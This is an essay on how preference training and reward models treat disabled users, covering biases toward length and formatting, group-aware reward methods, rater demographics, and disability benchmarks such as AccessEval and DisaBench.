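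Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared pairs of versions with the same content, one in markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold and lists) and one in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five language models acting as judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, and prompted judges aren't reward models. But developers use models like these to supply preference data, and a developer who replaced people with one of the four would probably get data that favours formatting more strongly.

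Reward models also tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score for three models, though some longer answers deserve to score higher. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on comparisons in which a person had chosen the shorter answer and that answer was no more heavily formatted than its rival. The models agreed with the person only 20% to 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Their error rate on ordinary comparisons is much lower, because this test includes only cases where preferring the longer answer is wrong, but these are the cases that matter to someone who needs a short answer.

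Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by editing only the last layer of each reward model, which raised agreement by 18 points on average. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. Such corrections also change the scores for everyone, so they may help people who need short answers without teaching the model who those people are.

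All of this evidence measures the tastes of general voters and models. The claim that those tastes hurt screen reader users is an inference from how the software works, and it is strongest for length. Bold probably matters much less, because most screen readers don't announce it by default. Headings and lists can help, since users can jump between them if the app marks them up properly. The worked example's 5% is therefore more believable for a long answer built around a badly coded table than for formatting in general. The French dataset doesn't identify voters, so researchers can't use it to compare the votes of people who listen to answers with those of people who read them.

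### Separate rewards for separate groups

The most direct remedy is to learn what each group prefers. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled setting without noise in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Separating the groups while learning rewards raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

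People belong to several groups at once. Someone may be blind, autistic and a second-language reader. Six overlapping groups can produce up to 64 combinations, most with very little data. To avoid training a model for each combination, the algorithm in Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) keeps one mix of answers per group and serves each person a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. After each comparison, it updates the mix for every group the rater belongs to.

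They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison. For the worst-served group in each run, distortion averaged 1.08, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 8% more than it got. With Nash learning on the pooled comparisons, distortion averaged 1.28. Serving the four coffees in equal proportions gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse with pooled training than with no training.

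This method requires information about which groups each person belongs to, both in training and whenever they use the assistant. Its accuracy for a group also depends on how many raters belong to that group. If a group makes up 0.5% of the pool, a developer who recruits at random would need about 200 times as many raters to give that group the same guarantee as the whole population. Recruiting directly from the group would be far cheaper.

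### Inferring the group from a person's choices

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates each person's tastes without labels. An encoder network uses a few of the person's comparisons to estimate a hidden variable, a short list of numbers that summarizes their tastes. The reward model takes this variable as an extra input, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. Developers train the two networks together to predict people's choices, with a penalty that keeps the hidden variable close to a standard distribution unless the choices justify moving it. The assistant can then adapt to a new user after they make a few comparisons.

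In the worked example, a model might need several comparisons to identify a screen reader user. If a new user picks the plain answer once, Bayes' rule gives only a 13% chance that they use a screen reader, because sighted readers are far more numerous and also pick it 35% of the time. The chance rises to 51% after three plain choices in a row and 89% after five. If screen reader users were 0.5% of the pool, it would be only 43% after five. These figures assume that both groups' choice rates are already known, but the model would have to estimate them from the same scarce data.

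The approach can't work with one comparison per person because, as Gölz and colleagues note, there is "no hope to cluster users". But asking for more comparisons burdens people who find each one tiring, such as those who type by eye gaze or have to listen to two long answers.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A worst-group objective trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, among the alternatives to a single pooled reward. MaxMin-RLHF sorts raters into groups by their choices if there are no labels, learns a reward model for each group, and then maximizes the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. The objective doesn't weight groups by size, so larger groups can't outvote a 5% minority.

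To decide which group is worst off, though, the developer has to compare rewards between groups, and Bradley-Terry fixes only the differences between answers within each group. In the worked example, if the developer sets the plain answer's reward to zero for both groups, the formatted answer leaves screen reader users at −2.94, so the objective selects the plain one. If the developer sets the formatted answer's reward to zero instead, the plain answer leaves sighted readers at −0.62, so the objective selects the formatted one. The selection changes even though the votes are the same. An outside measure, such as whether people completed their task, would give the groups a common scale.

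Very small groups are also a problem. Fifty comparisons give a noisy estimate of what a group wants, and an objective that always prioritizes the lowest-scoring group may fit that noise. If nobody labelled the group and the sorting step merges it into a larger one, it gets no protection. If everyone must receive the same kind of answer, protecting the minority means giving the majority something it likes less.

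### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers often ask several people to rate the same answer and keep only the majority's verdict, which discards the minority's ratings before training begins. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested alternatives in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender on five-point scales. About three people rated each of the 1,761 question-and-answer pairs, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the pairs.

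The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score how toxic the trained models' answers were.

| What went into training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

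Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it turns three ratings into one, as majority voting does. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from recording how strongly people felt. In a separate test, five-point ratings also reduced toxicity 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. Some of the 53% difference may still come from having more data, and the main text mentions no control for that.

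The experiment isolated preference training, but it didn't show that minorities got better answers. Ali and colleagues measured overall toxicity and compared groups defined by gender, politics and ethnicity, not disability. Each model still learned one way of answering for everyone. In the worked example, the screen reader users lost even though no votes were discarded.

Keeping disagreement in the data helps even less when the group is tiny. If 5% of raters use screen readers and each answer gets three random raters, 86% of answers would have no screen reader user rating them, and fewer than 1% would have a majority of screen reader users. When a single screen reader user disagrees with the other two raters, the record shows only a two-to-one split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges that with three raters per post it can't distinguish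 a real difference in judgement from a rater's misreading of the post.

Siththaranjan and colleagues look for hidden disagreement without knowing who the raters were. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and a wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affected the choices. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The answers explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores for models trained on each half separately, but 0.53 for a model trained on both.

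A developer can then be cautious by judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores. In one test, using the lowest 1% reduced how often one version of the reward model favoured harmful answers to trick prompts from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The same caution could steer an assistant away from a table that most people like but a few can't use. But the hidden split in this test was even. A group that makes up 0.5% of raters could fall entirely below the 1% cutoff, and its choices might not widen the range enough to be noticeable.

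## Who rates model answers, and what the ratings are for

No method of combining ratings can make up for missing ratings from people who were never asked or never took part. Researchers and companies publish little about who rates model answers, so it is hard to find out whether disabled people are among the raters.

### What researchers report about their raters

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the first large survey of who annotates data in natural language processing (NLP), the research field that produced language models. It covers 1,603 papers from the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers describe 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote text. In about 13% of the tasks, people compared or ranked items, as raters do for preference training.

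A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form about the people who did the work. The researchers checked this method on 41 papers they had coded by hand. The model's agreement with their final answers was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about chance. Two people coding independently reached 0.59.

The papers stated where the raters came from for 90% of tasks and how many items the raters handled for 86%, but they seldom described the raters themselves.

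| Reported about the raters | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Education or field of study | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for education are generous, because the form counted education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts.

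Disability is missing from the table because the form had no field for it, so the survey can't show how often papers mention disability. Such mentions are probably rare, since only 7% of recent tasks come with the raters' ages. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report characteristics such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation. A paper could follow that advice fully without reporting whether any of its raters used a screen reader.

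Actual reporting may be worse than these figures suggest. The researchers selected papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms like "human evaluation", which favours papers that emphasise their human raters. They also found that papers gave less detail when people evaluated a model's output than when people built a dataset. These findings don't cover the preference data that companies collect but don't publish.

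The survey also found that crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, carried out 47% of the tasks in the earlier period and 25% in the later one. The share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32% to 53%. A pool of graduate students may well include dyslexic people, but it is unlikely to include anyone with an intellectual disability or anyone who lost their sight at 75.

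### One pool that was asked about disability

Anthropic asked one group of raters about disability. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), it hired 324 US crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant say harmful things. At each turn of the conversation, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the picks from conversations with one version of the assistant, so these workers were raters for preference training as well as testers.

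Of the 324 workers, 115 completed a demographic survey, and nine of those (8%) reported a disability, compared with the CDC's figure of 28.7% for US adults. Four had difficulty with mobility, one with vision, one with cognition and one with self-care, and two chose "other". Nobody reported difficulty hearing.

Age probably explains part of the gap, since only two of the 115 were 65 or older and disability becomes more common with age. Chance could explain the low number of people with poor sight. If 2.5% of people have difficulty seeing, as in the Census Bureau's survey, a group of 115 would include about three of them on average, but one or none about a fifth of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain why only one person had a cognitive difficulty. At the national rate of 5.4%, the group would include about six on average, and one or none only about 1% of the time. But nearly two thirds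 of the workers didn't answer the survey, and those who did may not have been typical.

The survey also can't show how much influence the nine people had, because it was anonymous and Ganguli and colleagues couldn't match answers to conversations. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the conversations, so the person with a vision difficulty could have contributed hundreds of comparisons or hardly any. The survey doesn't show whether this person used a screen reader, either.

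These workers were judging which of two answers was more harmful, so a blind worker would have had little reason to reject an answer for being a badly coded table. Layout and length matter more in judging helpfulness, but Anthropic collected those comparisons through a separate interface, and the survey describes only the red team.

Elle's list of what the PRISM dataset records about participants doesn't include disability, so the number of disabled people in it is unknown rather than zero. A developer that never asked about disability may already have useful comparisons from disabled raters and could find them by contacting its raters again, while one that asked and found nobody has to recruit disabled raters.

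### Why the counts run low

Anthropic's survey used census categories, which are based on difficulty with particular functions and so miss some disabled people. Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out that US civil rights law can protect a disabled person who has no functional limitation. A dyslexic worker who reads slowly but well might not consider this a "cognitive difficulty" and could truthfully answer "none".

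Other raters have reasons not to answer truthfully. In *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets*, Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues (2022) review 190 datasets collected from disabled and older people and warn that disclosing a disability can expose someone to re-identification and to discrimination in healthcare and employment. Crowdworkers have particular reason for caution because the company asking about disability also pays them. If a published dataset includes only one blind rater and lists that person's age group and level of education, a colleague might recognize them. Anthropic's anonymous survey avoided this risk, but it left Anthropic unable to tell which comparisons came from disabled people.

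Kamikubo and colleagues also note that data collected to make AI fairer to disabled people could help someone build a system that detects disabilities. A developer could reduce these risks by asking raters how they read the answers instead of what condition they have. A reply such as "I listen to them" is more relevant to preference training than a diagnosis and reveals less about the rater, though it still reveals something.

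The rating task itself may also keep disabled people out. Anthropic paid most of its workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and found that they could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to $15 to $19. A worker who had to listen to both answers at every turn, or who typed by eye gaze, might take three times as long and earn $5 to $6.33 an hour. The 17 workers hired through another website received $20 an hour, so working slowly would not have reduced their hourly pay.

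Quality checks could have a similar effect. In 24% of the recent tasks covered by the NLP survey, researchers discarded some ratings or raters after collection. If a rating page has unlabelled buttons, a screen reader user may press the wrong one, and the mistakes would look like carelessness. Researchers can design rating sessions around disabled participants, as some have done for people with intellectual disabilities, but a developer must decide to do this before anyone can take part.

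Recruiting disabled people doesn't guarantee a representative sample either. In the 190 datasets, women and girls were underrepresented in the autism data, which matches known gaps in diagnosis. Older adults were well represented overall, but not in the data on autism or on developmental and learning disabilities.

### What a rater is there to do

How much a missing group matters depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers give raters three different roles, usually without saying which. Raters may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence about something, or hold authority over how the model behaves.

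**Extension** means that raters answer as the designers would if they had time. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. The OpenAI researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% on one measure. Coyne says that, on this view, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced, because the method calls for raters who resemble the designers. A blind applicant who kept rejecting tables that the designers liked would seem bad at the job.

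Designers may, however, want whatever works for their users, including blind users. Coyne allows for this and says they should then choose raters who can tell what works, but designers can do this only for needs they have already thought of.

Interviews suggest that people who build AI often don't consider the needs of neurodivergent users. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, spoke to 16 US researchers, designers and engineers working on chatbots, robots and similar systems. Twelve had not considered these users' accessibility needs. One had made a chatbot suitable for colour-blind people but said of neurodivergent users, "it's not something I consider". Another had provided for screen readers but was unsure how neurodivergence would affect people's use of the tool.

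Some interviewees guessed at what neurodivergent users need without having studied it. One supposed that these users would need a robot to motivate them, and another that a bot built to handle the spelling mistakes of second-language speakers would suit them too. Six of the 16 interviewees named their organization's priorities as a barrier to accessibility.

Hiring disabled designers may help, but it isn't a complete solution. Rizvi and colleagues recruited partly through groups for disabled people in technology, and five of their 16 interviewees were disabled or neurodivergent. One neurodivergent interviewee had no answer when asked about accommodations for neurodivergent people. The sample is small, and the study doesn't show that any of the interviewees designed preference training. But if the people who write rating instructions have similar gaps in their knowledge, raters who faithfully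 apply the writers' judgement will reproduce those gaps thousands of times.

Ratings serve as **evidence** when raters know something the designers don't. Whether an answer makes sense through a screen reader is a matter of fact, and people who use one are well placed to judge it. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Judging facts of this kind requires a wide range of raters, but the groups need not be represented in proportion to their size. A developer needs enough screen reader users to find the faults, even if their share of the raters is many times their share of the population.

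This role also undermines a common defence of majority voting, Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, adding independent judges makes a majority vote more accurate if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong. If sighted raters each had a 40% chance of correctly picking which of two answers works better in a screen reader, a majority of three independent raters would be right only 35% of the time.

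Raters can also provide evidence of what people in general prefer, as poll respondents do. For this purpose, Coyne recommends using a proportional sample and keeping the percentages instead of recording only which side won. The data would then include disabled people, but in small numbers, and a reward model that gives everybody the same answer could still fail to reflect their preferences.

Who takes part in such a poll would matter less if people mostly agreed. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 finished models on 2,262 social dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and had ten people choose between the actions in each dilemma. On some dilemmas all ten agreed. When at least eight agreed, some of the strongest models still recommended the other action in 15% to 20% of cases. On dilemmas with this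 much agreement, changing the raters might make little difference, and the more pressing problem would be that models depart from what a large majority of people think.

But ten people can easily agree when none of them belongs to a given small group. If 1% of the population were blind, about 90% of randomly chosen panels of ten would include no blind person. A threshold of eight out of ten can also be met when two people disagree for good reason. In one dilemma, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit the fear to an equally frightened team. Nine of the ten people advised hiding it, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Rizvi and colleagues note that autistic people often feel pressure to mask their natural behaviour, which harms their wellbeing. An autistic manager might be better off with Claude's advice, which the study counts as a failure.

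Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that models gave much less varied advice than people did. Even when people split about evenly on a question, a model asked it 20 times gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average. The study didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show which stage of training produced this uniformity.

**Authority** means that raters have a right to decide, whether or not they have special knowledge. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, which gets its standing from being a random or representative sample of the public. On this view, disabled people have a claim to take part even if their choices match everyone else's. A rating website that doesn't work with a screen reader would be objectionable for the same reason as a polling station reachable only by stairs.

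Legislatures usually settle disagreements by majority rule. Coyne notes that people who lose one vote can accept this more easily if they have a chance to win others. Screen reader users have little chance of winning on questions of layout, because they are the same small minority every time. Coyne mentions the view that groups too small to earn a seat by numbers should still have some influence, and says this may justify giving a minority's votes more weight.

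Developers sometimes mix the roles in ways that defeat their purpose. In one of Coyne's examples, a developer recruits a varied group to learn about different kinds of harm, then averages their judgements. Coyne also warns about companies that keep control of decisions but present them as the raters'. A company could drop every rater who disagreed with its staff, then advertise that disabled people had rated its assistant.

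Coyne advises dividing the rating task into parts and deciding the raters' role separately for each. For a simplified leaflet about a medicine, pharmacists could check whether any warning is missing, and people with intellectual disabilities could show whether they understood it. The tone might be for the leaflet's readers to decide. Asking only which leaflet is better would mix all three judgments.

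### When the public writes the principles

Members of the public can also help choose the principles a model applies. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, using Anthropic's method of training on written principles, and the participants produced a principle about disability.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults and asked them what rules an AI chatbot should follow. On a website, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 proposals, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and those that training couldn't carry out.

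The researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The cutoff for keeping a statement was about 0.72, which gave the public's list as many separate ideas as the one Anthropic was already using. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other would score 0.77 and be kept. A statement supported by 98% and 70% would score 0.69 and be dropped, even though more than two thirds of each group agreed with it.

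Three of the surviving statements were about disability, and the researchers merged them into one of the final list's 75 principles. It favours answers that show understanding of disabled people and are "adaptable, accessible, and flexible" to them. The researchers had also seeded the vote with a statement that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, but no such principle is on the list. Voters seem to have agreed more easily on accessibility for disabled people than on priority for marginalized people in general.

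Nobody knows how many disabled people took part. The sample matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on disability, and the researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group. They also admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The scoring method protects groups large enough to show up in the voting patterns. A few screen reader users would be too small a group for that, so the principle made the list because many other people supported it.

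Huang and colleagues then trained two models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's standard list of 58 principles, none specifically about disability. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the human comparisons about helpfulness and the random seeds. They tested both on BBQ, the set of short stories that checks for stereotypes, using stories that don't contain enough information to answer the question. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement for disability was comparatively large. The researchers suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain this.

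This is one of the few experiments to isolate a part of preference training and report a result about disability. The difference between the models probably comes from the two lists of principles, although chance may have played some part because only one model was trained on each list. But there are several reasons to doubt that the disability principle caused the difference.

The lists overlap in only about half of their ideas, so dozens of other principles also changed, and some of these could easily affect BBQ. Under the public's list, the model should avoid giving information without high confidence and ask for clarification when a question is unclear. When a BBQ story gives too little information, the right answer is "unknown", so a model that had learned caution would score better without having learned anything about disability. Bias also fell for the categories unrelated to disability,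 which suggests a more general cause.

The principle may also have had little effect on the model. If training used each of the 75 principles equally often, this one would have been used in about 1.3% of the comparisons. The researchers generated those comparisons from prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and they say that prompts suited to the public's principles might have been better. Comparing two refusals to help with a crime, for example, teaches a model little about giving accessible instructions.

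BBQ doesn't measure accessibility, and Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles. They had US crowdworkers compare the two models' answers, and these raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. But if the public model had become easier to use with a screen reader, sighted raters might well have missed it. A better experiment would train a third model on the public's list without the disability principle, then have disabled people use all three.

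## How models answer disabled users, and who judges the harm

Researchers who can't find out who rated a model's answers can still question the finished model and score its answers. The largest studies of disability have another model do the scoring, which is the least expensive method. In smaller studies, disabled people judge the answers themselves. They find problems that automatic scoring misses, though they often disagree about what counts as a problem.

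### Adding a disability to the question

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) measured how a model's answer changes when the question mentions a disability. They used GPT-4o to draft 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and checked them by hand. They then made nine more versions of each question, each mentioning a different type of disability. For example, one neutral question is about how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its disability versions is about how they can do this for children with vision impairments. Twenty-one models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the neutral questions and all 2,106 disability versions.

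The researchers scored every answer in three ways. VADER, a tool that adds up positive and negative words, measured the tone. A classifier called Regard estimated how favourably the text portrays people. The language model Qwen2.5-72B marked the answer out of ten for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. For each measure, they reported how often the disability version scored at least 5% lower than its neutral counterpart.

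Marks out of ten dropped in 23% of pairs for the best model, Phi-3.5-mini, and 57% for the worst, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The figure was 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Marks dropped most often on questions about speech impairments, in 48% of pairs, compared with 42% for hearing and mobility and 37% for vision. Tone became more negative in 50% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model. Larger models tended to get better marks, but their tone did not improve.

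The 48% figure for speech is the share of answers that got worse, not the size of the drop. Many of the drops were probably small. In a check on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, only 12% of pairs fell by 20% or more. Panda and colleagues also don't report how often the disability version scored higher. Two answers to different questions will seldom get the same score, so random variation alone could produce a drop in close to half the pairs. Their significance tests show that average scores were lower for the disability versions in all 21 models, so there is a real difference, but its size is unclear.

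Some of it may also come from the questions. Advising a person with a speech impairment on starting a podcast takes knowledge that general podcasting advice doesn't, so a model could do worse because the question is harder. The user still gets a worse answer, but the remedy would be better information rather than less prejudice. In other pairs, such as a speech impairment and planning an emergency fund, the disability hardly matters, and it isn't obvious what a judge should reward in the answer.

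The clearest failures were plain errors, such as recommending captions and sign language interpreters to people with visual impairments, or a screen reader to people who couldn't hear. One model invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. The models seem to have learned to associate certain aids with disability in general, but not reliably which disabilities each aid is for.

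*AccessEval* can only measure how models respond when the question mentions a disability. If a blind person asks the neutral version, without mentioning their disability, they get the neutral answer. That answer may be just as hard to use with a screen reader, but the benchmark would not record a problem.

### Which disabilities models mention

Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, studied which disabled people models address when a question is about disability in general. They asked 17 models 35 questions, such as how workplaces could become more welcoming to people with disabilities. GPT-4.1 then searched each answer for passages about the same nine types of disability and rated the depth of each from 0 to 3. An answer scores 1 for stating that people with vision impairments face challenges, 2 for adding that they may use screen readers, and 3 for listing several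 aids, such as braille devices and tactile maps.

The average answer covered between 44% and 64% of the nine types, depending on the model. Coverage was very uneven:

| Type of disability | Share of answers that mention it, lowest to highest model | Share of GPT-4.1's answers that reach depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 74–94% | 34% |
| Mobility | 71–89% | 29% |
| Hearing | 60–86% | 9% |
| Mental health | 23–63% | 0% |
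| Speech | 11–34% | 3% |
| Genetic and developmental | 14–43% | 0% |

None of the 17 models ever reached depth 3 on the last category, which includes Down syndrome. A town council that used one of these answers to plan a new library would probably read about ramps and braille, and perhaps nothing about visitors with intellectual disabilities.

The scoring favours long answers that name many groups, but the researchers capped answers at 512 tokens. That leaves about 57 tokens, or a couple of sentences, for each of the nine types of disability. An answer that explained three types well would score lower on coverage than one that briefly named all nine, though it might be better for a reader who needs a short answer. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions and judged the answers, and it also got the highest coverage score. A second model agreed with its judgements fairly well (0.71 for coverage and 0.63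 for depth, where 1 is perfect), but Dash and colleagues left checking the scores against people's judgements to future work.

### What an automatic judge can detect

Panda and colleagues compared their judge with three human annotators, who marked 1,200 answers. The judge ranked the answers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.84, so it is a good substitute for these three annotators. But the annotators used the same instructions as the judge, and the paper doesn't say whether any of them were disabled.

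Under those instructions, clarity and organization together count for one point out of ten. An accurate answer could therefore score nine even if its layout made it useless to someone listening through a screen reader. A model that judges text can't detect this problem unless its instructions describe it. It can detect faults that are visible in the words, such as recommending captions to a blind person, provided it is more accurate on the subject than the model it is judging.

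Simpler tools do much worse. Kim and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on answers that annotators had labelled harmful to disabled people. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 1% of these answers, and a hate speech detector caught 2%. Such tools are meant to detect abuse, and little in these answers was abusive.

VADER could make the opposite mistake. It scores individual words, so an accurate answer about "hearing loss" may look negative just because it contains "loss". This might help explain why questions about hearing had the largest fall in tone in *AccessEval*, with a drop in 67% of pairs. Someone would have to ask deaf people whether they consider those answers gloomy.

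### DisaBench

Kim and colleagues at Microsoft built the *DisaBench* test from disabled people's accounts of what goes wrong. More than 100 disabled people, recruited through an employee network, took part in five one-hour online workshops. The team combined their accounts with its own attempts to make models fail, and arrived at twelve categories of harm.

Some of the categories, such as stereotyping and dehumanization, would appear in any list of this kind. Others are easier for an outsider to miss, such as advice to mask a disability. Another is "behavior reinforcement", in which a model encourages a pattern of thought or action that is already hurting the user. "Digital strain" covers answers so long or so inconsistently formatted that they overload people who process information differently. This category relates most closely to the worry that preference training rewards length and formatting,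 but it accounts for only 12 of the 175 prompts.

The team wrote 81 benign prompts, of the sort a user might send, and 94 adversarial ones designed to provoke a bad answer. One benign prompt asks how a blind person can cook an egg, while an adversarial one asks for reasons why people with visual impairments shouldn't vote. Three models answered every prompt, giving 525 answers. Two annotators from a group of four labelled each answer as harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it. Between them, the four had experience of mobility disabilities, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision. A fifth person settled the 143 disagreements.

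| | Judged harmful after disputes were settled |
|---|---|
| All answers | 23.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.0% |
| Grok-3 | 22.9% |
| Phi-4 | 16.0% |
| Prompts about vision | 37.3% |
| Prompts about hearing and speech | 30.0% |
| Prompts about neurodiversity and learning | 17.5% |

Stereotyping was the most common harm. Harmful answers also followed 13.9% of benign prompts. In one case, the model told a blind person to check whether an egg was done by touching the hot pan. In another, a Deaf person asked about careers and received a list of jobs that Deaf people can have. A third user, who felt unsafe leaving the house, asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. The model supplied it, which is likely to make a person with agoraphobia more afraid.

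In the agoraphobia example, the model did what the user asked. A rater without agoraphobia comparing two such answers could easily pick the longer list because it follows the instruction more fully. Preference training could therefore make this kind of harm more likely, although Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

The gap between vision and neurodiversity is harder to interpret. It appeared in all three models and in nine of the ten comparable categories, so it doesn't come from one bad model or a few odd prompts. Models may really serve blind people worse. But the team wrote the prompts by hand, and those about blindness may have been harder to answer than those about dyslexia. The annotators also tended to give the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories that matched their own experience, so four other annotators might have found a different gap.

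These figures don't estimate how often models harm disabled people in everyday use. More than half of the prompts were provocations, and the team based even the benign ones on failures it already knew about. The three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Phi-4, which did best, is Microsoft's own model. Hiding the models' names from the annotators should have limited any favouritism, but the annotators included members of the team who had helped define the harms they were looking for.

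### Is there a disabled preference?

The two annotators gave the same label to 73% of the answers. They called most answers safe, so two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.31. It was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters.

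The harm rate therefore depends heavily on how the disputes are settled. Both annotators called 67 answers harmful, or 13% of the total, while at least one called 210 harmful, or 40%. The reported rate is 23.6% because the fifth person sided with the annotator who saw harm in 57 of the 143 disputes. The benchmark was meant to capture disabled people's judgement, but this person, who decided more than a quarter of the answers, was an expert in making models fail and had no lived experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, the adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category.

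If developers try to fix preference training by adding disabled raters, a few would probably be enough to judge physical danger, because they mostly agree about it. They disagree more about pity, so pooling their labels would produce a score that represents hardly anyone's view. Coyne's idea of raters as sources of evidence fits the hot pan example well, since there is a fact to discover, but it fits pity less well because two disabled people may want to be spoken to in different ways.

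Some of the disagreement in *DisaBench*, however, may be between people who don't share a disability. The annotators took turns, so an autistic person might have judged an answer meant for a blind user. That person would be a proxy rater, someone who judges on behalf of a group they don't belong to, while a blind annotator would be a target-group rater. *DisaBench* also states that its authors had no direct experience of being deaf or hard of hearing. Mistakes by proxy raters could partly explain the low kappa.

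In one study, even people with the same disability showed low agreement about which language was ableist, meaning that it treats disabled people as inferior. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a character with a different disability. They asked 110 people to mark ableist language in the story about their own disability, with fifteen to eighteen people reading each story. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for larger groups, was about 0.18 for autism and for reduced mobility, 0.30 for blindness and 0.40 for intellectual or learning disabilities.

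These people all had a university degree and some training or coursework on disability or diversity, and had read the same definition of ableism. A broader group would probably have disagreed even more. But the stories were chosen to contain subtle ableism, where disagreement is most likely. Blind people who disagree about whether a story is condescending might well agree that they can't follow a garbled table.

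### From tragic stories to cheerful ones

Researchers at Google had already noticed that disabled people's objections didn't fit the usual labels. For *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled people talked to a chatbot. Each conversation began with a request for a story about a person with disabilities doing something ordinary, such as completing a task or going to work. Participants then asked the chatbot about the story.

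Participants were bothered by how familiar the chatbot's stories were, though they rarely called them toxic or offensive. In one, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, until a little girl carries him over. In another, a man with no legs becomes a comedian because he is tired of people laughing at him, and earns enough to buy new legs. When the request didn't name a disability, the chatbot most often wrote about a wheelchair user. Participants once asked it explicitly about invisible disabilities and got a story about a girl with no arms or legs.

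Participants recognized "inspiration porn", a term for stories that use disabled people to inspire everyone else. One said that "the bot has a non-disabled mind". In a follow-up survey, Gadiraju and colleagues asked participants to rate responses for toxicity, hatefulness and similar qualities, then to suggest other criteria. Participants proposed 33, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". The *DisaBench* categories draw directly on this work.

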